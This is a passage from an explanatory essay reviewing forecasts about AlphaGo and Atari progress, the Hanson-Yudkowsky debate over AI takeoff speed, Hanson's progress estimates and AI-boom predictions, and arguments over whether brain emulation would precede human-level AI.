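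Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to anyone and that he remembered the superforecasters being near 20%, and he linked to one example. The commenter found that a fair number of Metaculus users had said 20%, but that more than 80% of users had gone higher. Yudkowsky's recollection is hard to rule out without a record of the superforecasters as a group, but the figures for the wider crowds show that they did not think a win unlikely.

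The larger surprise had probably come in January, when DeepMind revealed the win over Fan Hui. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, when the match was still secret, and closed on 1 March with the crowd at 90%. Its record also includes a score that averages the quantity

$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

over the life of the question, where p is the probability the crowd gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% throughout earns zero. The crowd scored −4.4, so it must have spent much of the time well below 50%. If it moved to 90% on the day of DeepMind's announcement, its forecast before that day averaged about 27%. If it moved more slowly, the earlier average was higher.

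A rise from about 27% to 90% is a large update, which supports Yudkowsky's broader point that AlphaGo surprised forecasters. But since they had given a program a 27% chance of beating a professional within about a year, they evidently expected it to happen fairly soon, not in a decade, and were unsure of the year.

The crowd later moved too far the other way. After AlphaGo won the first two games, the final forecast on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%. If the games were independent, that implied about a 91% chance of AlphaGo winning each one. Lee won the fourth game. One miss at 25% is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, but the forecast shows how far the first two games had moved them.

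### Atari scores at equal compute

Brundage's Atari forecast at first seemed more successful. In April 2016 he plotted the best mean and median human-normalised scores by date and extrapolated each both linearly and exponentially. In May he predicted a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. In early 2017 he judged this about right, because the scores in two new DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and top of the range. A year later he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or 250% if he counted a program whose settings researchers had tuned separately for each game. The forecast was too high if that program is excluded.

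He then made three forecasts for the end of 2017.

| Forecast for the best score | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median between 300% and 500% | 80% | 434% |
| Median between 400% and 500% | 60% | 434% |
| Mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Above 1,500% |

All three forecasts came true. The median score came from Ape-X, a system in which many copies of a program play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. It used far more computing power and play than earlier programs. When Brundage asked Marc Bellemare to check the results, Bellemare warned that such a comparison was partly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He thought all three forecasts would be wrong if programs had to use the same amount of computing as before. The best median Brundage could find with resources similar to those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223%.

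Marking the three forecasts false because of Bellemare's caveat raises Brundage's Brier score for the year from 0.22 to 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. He had extrapolated from past scores without considering how much computing each had taken, although he had made the same complaint about the trend in Go. Scores stayed on his trend line in 2017 because researchers used more computers. Bellemare still saw significant progress in the mean and median scores at equal compute, so better methods also contributed, but not enough to keep scores on the line by themselves.

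### If money explains the jump

If Brundage was right that much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware and effort, then Yudkowsky's argument that DeepMind had found something close to the foundations of human intelligence is weaker, because a large budget would explain part of the result. But Brundage's explanation should not reassure anyone who worries about how soon advanced AI will arrive, because a company can multiply its budget in a year without waiting for a new insight that may take decades.

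Brundage wanted people to be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo as a single event, but he also took it as a sign that deep reinforcement learning keeps improving with more hardware and data, and that many experts working on a hard problem can solve it. He added that human level was "not a magical stopping point". Atari programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015, then moved well past it.

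Spending did grow quickly. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had increased about tenfold a year, and 300,000-fold between the two programs in its title. AlexNet was the network behind the 2012 jump in image recognition. Better chips explained some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and organisations being willing to pay for them.

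Skeptics could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. *On AI and Compute* reports Ryan Carey's argument that the computing used in the largest projects was doubling every three and a half months, while the amount a dollar could buy grew 4 to 12 times more slowly. Companies were making up the difference by spending more, and he estimated that even firms the size of Google could keep this up for only about another two and a half years. If progress mainly followed spending, it would have to slow when spending slowed.

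Carey's argument is strongest if better methods add little, but AlphaGo Zero is evidence that they added a lot in Go. Each of its two main changes to the network design added more than twice as many Elo points as AlphaGo had gained from moving to 176 GPUs. DeepMind had spent money on researchers as well as chips, so a jump in performance that came from spending could still be partly due to new ideas.

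## Why did Robin Hanson think a Go program said little about general AI?

Robin Hanson thought sudden advances at single tasks were normal for software and were little evidence of when a system could do nearly everything. Unlike Brundage's objection, his did not depend on how early AlphaGo had come, and it would have applied even if the program had been twenty years ahead of the trend.

### The foom dispute

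Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing since late 2008 about whether one AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. They began on Overcoming Bias and, according to LessWrong's guide to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Yudkowsky thought an AI might learn to improve its own design, with each improvement helping it find the next. Within weeks or even hours, it could be "way the hell smarter than anything else around", as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate, quotes him. Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he expected many firms and machines to share in the growth by trading and copying each other's advances. If Yudkowsky was right, people would have to solve the safety problem before the first such system existed, because they would have no time afterwards.

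During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that progress in Go supported his side. Hanson argued with him there, then set out his own view on his blog.

### Firms, nations and software

Hanson began with ordinary products, where a small team working in secret at one firm can occasionally find something that makes its product much better. He called progress "lumpy" when a few large steps account for much of it. But large steps are rare, and most of the value comes from many small improvements that people find through detailed practice, with little help from abstract theory.

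A nation improves much more steadily than a firm because its progress combines the work of a great many teams. A textbook formula, which is not in Hanson's post, shows how large the difference can be. If N firms of equal size improve independently, and each firm's yearly gain has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of their average gain is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If each firm's gain typically varies by 30 percentage points from year to year, the average over 10,000 firms varies by only 0.3 points.

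Hanson saw the same pattern in software. One clever idea can greatly improve a program that does a single job. An operating system contains tools for many jobs, so it takes a much larger team to build, and no one idea improves the whole very much.

Hanson defined general AI in economic terms, as software with near-human competence at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. Such software would cover a range of tasks as broad as a nation's, while a Go program covers one as narrow as a typical product's. AlphaGo could therefore be a large advance by a small team without being unusual for software. If general AI resembled other broad software, a great many teams would build it together and none would be far ahead.

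This argument is vulnerable because it assumes that the firms improve independently. A discovery that improved all 10,000 at once would not average out. Yudkowsky believed that general intelligence could rest on such discoveries. His main example was the human brain, which he thought had a better architecture than a chimpanzee's and had therefore made people better at almost everything. Hanson thought the human advantage came mostly from culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned.

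In his April 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Hanson said that his view of the brain was the main reason he doubted foom. He thought the brain had many modules with different structures and that a single mental task might use several of them, so improving one module would not help much overall. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that a few insights might still be enough to build an AI that quickly learned how to improve at many things. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expected, but the complexity would come from its own learning.

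Hanson also doubted that any project could keep a decisive lead. Europeans innovated faster than other people during the Industrial Revolution, but they needed to trade, and their innovations spread. He granted that early humans had gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could neither copy them nor trade with them. To gain a similar advantage, an AI would have to manage without trading or cooperating with anyone.

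### What would have changed his mind

Hanson wrote that the chance of foom was above zero but that it had received too much attention for its importance. To be convinced, he wanted somebody to build a formal dataset of software projects and innovations and find a group of AI programs whose gains were unusually large and unusually general. Researchers could then estimate how likely one small team was to produce a large share of general AI's value.

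In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson announced funding for related work of his own. He would use decades of experience with software to describe its economics, including what goes into making it and how people use it. The study covered ordinary software, so it could supply the baseline for his comparison but not the unusual group of AI programs to compare with it.

By September 2019, when he spoke to AI Impacts, Hanson had some rough measures of lumpiness, or how much progress comes in large steps. One was how citations are distributed among papers. The most-cited papers receive only a fairly small share of all citations, and he said the pattern is about the same in every academic field. Another was the speed and efficiency of the best locomotive since about 1800, which rose in steps that were mostly small compared with the total gain. He agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but he thought it was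 in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. Earlier booms had also produced demonstrations that amazed people at the time.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people will get. Suppose general AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance that it arrives is about 0.5% each year and about 9.5% over the next twenty years. If it instead needs 100 equally unpredictable discoveries in sequence, each taking two years on average, the average is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only about 20 years, and the chance that it arrives within twenty years is practically zero. Hanson thought AI was much closer to the second case, so he saw little need to prepare for a surprise.

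The second case is reassuring only if people know roughly how many discoveries remain. If 95 of the 100 have already been made, the last five will take about ten years. Hanson had tried to find out how far along the field was by asking people with long experience in it.

### Centuries at the old pace

Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), written after he attended a conference on probability methods in AI, he guessed that his old research area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, and he saw no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

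If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same pace, the time remaining is

$$\frac{T}{f} - T$$

For 5% in twenty years, this gives 20 / 0.05 − 20 = 380 years. For 10%, it gives 180 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

Over the next five years he asked experts he met at conferences and talks the same question, and added their answers to the post. The last column below gives the formula's result for some of those answers.

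| Expert and field | Asked | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, language | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

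Others said that machines had surpassed humans about twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions.

Hanson's question had some merits. He asked people about progress they had seen in a field they knew, which is easier than naming a date for general AI. He also asked them to judge each field as it had been defined twenty years earlier, because people looking back are tempted to redefine a field around its successes. He distrusted direct forecasts of 40 or 50 years. In surveys, researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, though the two should come fairly close together.

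But the sample was only about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet. Nobody had defined a unit of distance to human level, so one person might say 5% and another 20% for the same progress. The biggest problem was the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, with its pace doubling every five years. If the doubling continues, the field covers another 80% in the next twenty years and the remaining 15% in about one more, so it reaches human level in about 21 years instead of the 380 it would take at a constant pace.

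Some of Hanson's own experts had noticed progress speeding up. Kautz saw it in language over the previous five years, and Dollar saw it in robotic grasping. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports that, of the nine people whose views on pace Hanson had recorded, four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down.

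AI Impacts had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey, so it could compare the results. It applied Hanson's formula to each answer and took the median, counting from 2020.

| Group | People | Median years to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
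| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson had suggested that his figures were longer because he asked only people with twenty years' experience. The survey partly supports this, since veterans' answers implied much longer times. But there were only eight veterans, and even their answers came to less than half of his 372 years.

Experience can bias the answers in either direction. Newcomers may overrate recent work. But if most progress is recent, veterans' averages include many slow early years and so understate the current pace. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents said progress in their field had sped up, which favours the view that veterans' answers are too low.

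### Pipes and prediction

In December 2016, Hanson turned from general AI to what deep learning might soon do for business. In *This AI boom will also bust*, he asked readers to imagine an improvement in pipes. It could be worth as much as the world spends on pipes if it made every kind cheaper. An improvement that helped only the very largest pipes might produce spectacular demonstrations and press coverage, but the total gain would probably be smaller, because most of the value of pipes comes from many small uses.

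Hanson thought deep learning was like the improvement for large pipes because it worked best with plentiful data and skilled staff, which few firms had. His most widely shared tweet so far had passed on a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, is one of the simplest prediction methods. Hanson had heard that in the areas where prediction was most valuable, most attempts to use the new methods created less value than the old methods would have. Firms were adopting the new methods partly to look up to date, and neglecting the duller work of deciding what to predict and cleaning the data.

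A LessWrong reader who had built neural networks that summer reported the same experience. Nearly all the work had gone into getting good training data, and with good data the team's previous method would have done just as well and run faster.

Hanson compared this with a well-known 2013 estimate by Frey and Osborne that 47% of US employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. He argued that if they were right, businesses should already be finding huge new sources of revenue in many areas. He thought self-driving cars could plausibly succeed, but replacing most drivers over a few decades would be within the historical range for automation. Ten more occupations of that size would have to be automated in the same period to fall clearly outside that range. He concluded that, to the extent that the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust".

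### AlphaGo Zero reopens the argument

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In the essay MIRI published in October 2017, he argued that the program was evidence against Hanson's view in four ways.

He began with architecture, the overall design of a system. As he recalled the debate, Hanson had thought architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components. DeepMind had simplified AlphaGo's architecture, and the program had become stronger.

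Yudkowsky's second point was that, as he read Hanson, the skills people had built up over centuries should have stopped AI from gaining ability quickly in many areas. But AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go, and it played better without it.

Third, one laboratory had pulled ahead. Hanson expected AI firms to depend on components from many other firms, which should keep any one of them from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky argued that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it had to be because Google had special chips, DeepMind had unusual expertise, or both.

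Finally, Yudkowsky pointed to how quickly Go programs had improved. Within two years, they had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being so far ahead that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. His argument for foom relied on AI improving itself, but this progress had happened without any self-improvement. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such rapid progress. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

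Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But he argued that if even general AI was going to develop slowly, one field at a time, with help from a large market of suppliers, then a narrow program like AlphaGo Zero should not have developed the way it did.

The third point soon weakened. Within a few years, anyone could download KataGo, which was also far stronger than any human. DeepMind's lead in Go had been large but brief, roughly as Hanson would expect of a successful product.

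### One more tool

Hanson replied within days that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at specific tasks. Computers sort lists better than anyone, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than standard operations on tables of numbers. He argued that such tools had not brought the field close to general AI because most real problems require complicated combinations of them, and programmers spend most of their effort managing that complexity. He considered AlphaGo Zero a new tool of this kind and thought its makers deserved praise, but he doubted that it was the last tool anyone would need, "or even remotely close".

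Hanson agreed that architecture can matter a great deal for a simple tool, but he thought it matters much less than the mass of detail in a large system made of many tools. Foom would require researchers to have so many good tools that a few obvious combinations could do nearly every job. The team that found the last tool would then gain an enormous advantage. He did not believe this would happen, though he accepted that neither view was easy to disprove. Since he had always expected researchers to find more tools, he learned very little from the discovery of one more.

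In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that AlphaGo Zero's simplicity was itself evidence. Earlier game programs had combined many parts to capture the structure of a game, while AlphaGo Zero needed almost no information about Go, and its new design replaced several of the old parts. Hanson answered that he was treating the program as a move from N simple general tools to N + 1, and asked whether the reader thought it was stronger evidence than that. The reader did, because some tools can do more than others. Hanson denied that this tool gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier ones had.

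The reader had found a weakness in Hanson's way of counting, because if Hanson was asking how many parts a capable system needs, AlphaGo Zero had just lowered the number.

The same reader also thought AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth case than a first, after image recognition and Atari. Another participant saw two possible explanations. Simple systems might be replacing complicated ones in general, or a technology might have just become workable and researchers were trying the easiest uses first. The first explanation would require repeated insights, each allowing the system to learn something that researchers had been adjusting by hand.

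When asked what would make foom more believable, this participant named a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the evidence that would be most relevant.

### Simple designs and learned detail

The second kind of evidence has since appeared, at least for network design. The general models of 2025 and 2026 use descendants of a single design, the transformer, and were first trained on a single task, predicting text. Researchers did not build separate components for law, chemistry and programming. By a standard that Hanson accepted in 2017, this counts heavily against his claim that people would have to assemble broad ability from many tools.

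Hanson was closer to the truth about how much detail broad ability requires. A language model's code may be fairly short, but the trained network contains billions of numbers, learned mostly from human writing. During the original debate, Hanson had written that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", which describes language models well. But he underrated the possibility, which Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested, that a simple learning process could acquire the detail without people putting it together.

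The success of language models also limits what AlphaGo Zero showed about human knowledge, because language models are the most general systems and rely on that knowledge the most. Go programs could do without it because they could generate unlimited practice with exact rules. The review of the foom debate points out that DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program needed human games to get started, but it wrongly says the same of OpenAI's *Dota 2* program, which began from random play.

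Progress since then has involved both large and small ideas. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. One reader of the review disagreed. He or she bet that someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code within two or three years, and that at most two insights would explain the difference from GPT-3. Both could be right, since the first system to reach a new level often contains complications that later developers can remove.

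The progress estimate has held up much worse. At a constant pace, Kautz's answer about language implied human-level performance around 2196, and Cardie's implied about 2093. Mitchell's answer put human-level analogy nearly four centuries away, but someone later tried ten letter-string puzzles of the kind she had studied on an OpenAI model and judged that it got nine right. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. Even if they are wrong, fields that were supposed to need a century or more have come most of the way to human level in about a decade.

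Many people besides Hanson expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated it. AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly.

### Several firms, close together

Hanson's prediction about competition has held up better. No company has kept a long lead in general models. Google had the top score on one broad index of AI ability at the start of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both been at or near the top since. Companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar network designs, so an advance at one soon helps the rest.

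In the original debate, Yudkowsky expected this kind of sharing to be difficult because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that an improvement in one would be of little use to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge on one. The transformer's dominance is a good example of such convergence.

Hanson correctly predicted that the leaders would be close together, but he was mostly wrong about how they would divide up the work. He expected a great many firms to contribute, whereas a handful of very large companies train the leading models. Each company also produces a single model that handles most tasks itself, so the market is less specialized than he imagined.

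### A boom without a bust

In his 2016 essay, Hanson made one claim about technology and another about the economy. The first was that deep learning would help only large organisations with plenty of data. This no longer holds because of language models, which, in Hanson's terms, work on small pipes too. One company can train a model at great expense, and millions of people can then use it for small jobs such as drafting a letter or correcting a spreadsheet. A small firm needs no dataset or specialists to do this.

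The economic claim has proved more accurate. More than a decade after Frey and Osborne's estimate, AI has automated far fewer than half of all jobs, and businesses have changed how they work only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They accept that AI may transform the economy but reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

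Hanson's examples suggest why a technology that works can still spread slowly. Data may be in the wrong form, departments may not want to give up control of it, and a better prediction may be worth little until a firm reorganises around it. A more capable model removes only some of these obstacles.

The bust has not come. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%. Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum bet $5,000 against $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms published in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a crash requires at least two of three conditions, one of which is that OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion. In January 2026 it was running at over $20 billion a year, according to Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*.

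Transformer nevertheless called a crash highly likely, because OpenAI was far from making a profit and was reportedly seeking a valuation about 40 times its revenue. In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that the bubble was at its peak. He pointed to cash shortages at AI firms and a developing price war, but he also thought the boom could not last in any case because overall productivity gains would be disappointing. That was close to Hanson's reasoning in 2016.

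A crash in 2027 would not make Hanson's forecast right, since he predicted one "soon" and most booms end eventually. The boom he described was also much smaller than today's. Anyone who stayed out of AI on his advice would have missed most of its growth.

### Who was nearer the truth?

Yudkowsky has claimed that events proved him right. In 2021 he wrote that reality had turned out to lie well beyond his own position, in the opposite direction from Hanson's. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed to begin generalising and how fast such systems improved with more computing power.

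In the same passage, he conceded that because abilities could grow quickly without self-improvement, it was now more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence before any foom began. He wasn't sure this would help.

The 2023 review assessed the debate's predictions one at a time and found Hanson's record slightly better overall. These are its clearest verdicts, except for one not included here, which favoured Yudkowsky for expecting AI before brain emulation.

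| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hand-coding millions of facts lead to AI? | No | It is promising | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Better algorithms | More computing power matters a great deal | Hanson |

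Later evidence counted most against Yudkowsky on computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has shown this to be impossible, but AI progress in the following years depended on enormous amounts of computing power.

The reviewer could not determine who had been right about simple architectures. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer searched the text and could not find it. The missing argument affects how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for foresight, but it does not support Hanson's claim in 2016 and 2017 that broad ability would need many tools.

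Hanson barely changed his mind in the years after AlphaGo. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that general AI was probably still at least a century away, and that the key to intelligence was having many tools that were not fully general. He said he could be persuaded otherwise by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or by evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs. In 2023 the review put his estimate of the chance of AI doom below 1%, though its readers pointed out that he and Yudkowsky meant different things by "doom". By then others had taken up his side of the argument, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as the new holder of "the gradualist torch".

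Foom remains untested because nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic warned in the autumn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, in a securities filing that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI #193*. The result will look like the shared growth Hanson expected if several companies reach that point within months of one another and stay close together, and much more like foom if the first company pulls steadily away from the others.

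## Why did some expect brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI?

Hanson also expected people to copy human intelligence before they learned to design it. In June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by "ems" (emulations). An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. If ems came first, progress in machine learning, including at Go, would be a poor guide to when machines would match people.

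### What it takes to copy a brain

Much of the discussion relied on a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop that Hanson attended. *Whole Brain Emulation* divided brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation.

To scan a brain, researchers would preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's consensus was that each point in the scan should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then build a model from the images by tracing every neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimating how each one behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model and connect it to a simulated body and surroundings.

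Emulating a brain requires knowing how each kind of part responds to signals, but not why the parts are arranged as they are. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that researchers would need some understanding of the larger system, if only to know which data mattered and whether the model was working.

They also assumed that an emulation could ignore everything below some level of detail. Someone emulating an old computer tracks its bits and ignores the electric currents in its chips. The brain might have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the synapse, but nobody knew where it was. If there isn't one, emulation may be impossible in practice.

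The computing power required depends heavily on the level of detail. A model that tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons has about 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation 100 times a second, so it needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of when $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the ordinary-computer trend |
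|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most people at the workshop thought that emulation would require modeling the brain at a level of detail somewhere between firing neurons and chemical concentrations. The computing requirement rises ten-million-fold across that range, but the estimated date moves by only 25 or 45 years, because computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years on the faster trend and every 6.4 years on the slower one. Emulation therefore looked much easier to forecast than AI, since even a huge error about the brain's computing requirements would shift the date by only decades if the trend in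 computing continued.

The slower trend has been more accurate so far. On that trend, a $1 billion computer would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2023, compared with about 2008 on the faster trend. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, reached that speed in 2022.

Scanning and translation had no comparable trend. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the hardest steps to forecast were some of the most specialised ones, such as inferring how a synapse behaves from an image, because few people worked on them and there was no large market for them.

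### Hanson's argument

In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared a brain emulation, or em, to old software on a new computer. A programmer could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or the programmer could write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Hanson thought the brain's software could be moved by this second method. It would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans and a model of each kind of brain cell, all of which he expected within roughly a century.

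Hanson's date for the arrival of brain emulations, or ems, was not essential to his book. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he wrote that ems could take many centuries and still come before human-level AI of the usual kind. He estimated that such AI was two to four centuries away or more at past rates of progress.

If ordinary AI were 300 years away and emulation 100, to use purely illustrative numbers, a new learning method that brought ordinary AI 20 years closer would be a major advance, but emulation would still arrive 180 years earlier. AlphaGo would have had to bring ordinary AI more than 200 years closer to change the order. Hanson saw AlphaGo as one more of the many tools that general AI would need, so he had no reason to think it had done anything close to that. AlphaGo also didn't show which tools were still missing, whereas anyone could list what emulation still lacked.

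The weak point in this argument is the estimate that ordinary AI was 300 years away. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that AI, unlike emulation, had no "clear metric of how far we are from success", but this also meant that AI could be close. Hanson relied on his own estimate and those of other AI veterans. If they were ten times too long, ordinary AI was 30 years away and would arrive well before emulation, even if everything in the emulation roadmap was correct. A reader who distrusted those estimates could not use emulation as a separate reason to discount AlphaGo.

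### The exchange with Shulman and Yudkowsky

Hanson had described a world of brain emulations, or ems, in November 2008, during *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He predicted that dozens of groups would try to build an em once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that the leader would be at most about a year ahead. When commenters objected, he explained that he was assuming emulation without other kinds of machine intelligence, so the exchange covered what ems would do but didn't address whether they would come first.

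Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, argued that emulation could itself lead to foom. In his model, s is the number of researcher-years spent on improving emulations, h is the amount of computing hardware a project has, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Better software raises e, which adds researchers, who then improve the software further. A project with 5,000 human staff that could suddenly run 5 million copies of its best engineers would do a year's worth of its old research in about nine hours. Shulman expected governments to seize such a project, or its owners to keep the method secret while they improved it.

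Hanson replied that profits from brain emulations (ems) would not give a firm a special advantage in research, since anyone else with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that a firm with the only affordable ems would get far more research per dollar than its rivals. If Shulman was right, people who expected emulation first had no more reason to feel safe than people who expected AI first.

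Hanson expected engineers to use software shortcuts to make the first ems several orders of magnitude cheaper. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without knowing how the brain worked, and thought that people who could do it without driving the ems insane could also make them smarter. If he was right, an affordable em might require much of the knowledge that copying a brain was supposed to make unnecessary.

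After the book came out, Hanson heard from people who thought it wasn't strange enough. Their most common objection was that ems would build ordinary AI within hours, so an age of em would be too short to matter. He answered in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that the economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI progress corresponds to 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. In Voices in AI's *Episode 60*, he estimated that ems would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, ten months would feel like more than 800 years.

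Hanson's critics imagined a million brilliant ems, each running a million times faster than a human, finishing three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He pointed out that they would cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed. He also cited cases in which progress had grown only with the square root of the number of researchers. That adjustment alone would lengthen the tenth of a second only to about eight hours, so his reply depended on the point about cost and on his further claim that most useful innovation happens outside formal research.

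### Hopes and forecasts

Many people in AI-risk circles wanted emulation to come first, which is easy to confuse with expecting it to. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the vast majority in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI. People already know a lot about human psychology, and fast copies of trustworthy people could help supervise less human systems. The poll did not measure how likely the participants thought emulation was to come first.

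A survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom came closer to measuring expectations by asking which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. According to the notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a LessWrong discussion that Grace led, 46% of respondents from conferences on general AI included brain emulation, while none of those from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did.

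In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that emulation was very unlikely within about fifteen years because it needed several difficult technologies that did not exist yet. He was less sure about AI, since somebody might conceivably find the missing insight soon, although he thought this unlikely. Like Hanson, he saw emulation as a series of known steps and AI as a route with unknown gaps, but he concluded from those gaps that AI could arrive at a wide range of dates, including early ones.

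Yudkowsky expected ordinary AI to arrive before brain emulation. Paul Christiano, in the reading group, also thought emulation itself was somewhat unlikely to be how machines reached human level.

### Learning from part of a brain

Christiano argued that a partial understanding of the brain would speed up ordinary AI before anyone had a complete emulation. As researchers learned more, they could leave out unnecessary detail, reproduce particular abilities or borrow principles for other AI systems.

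Grace had compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where the thief gains nothing until the lock opens and then gains everything at once. Christiano thought the comparison was partly apt, since emulation could still bring a very large jump if neuroscience remained weak while scanning and computing improved. But he thought it more likely that people would learn something useful on the way to emulation.

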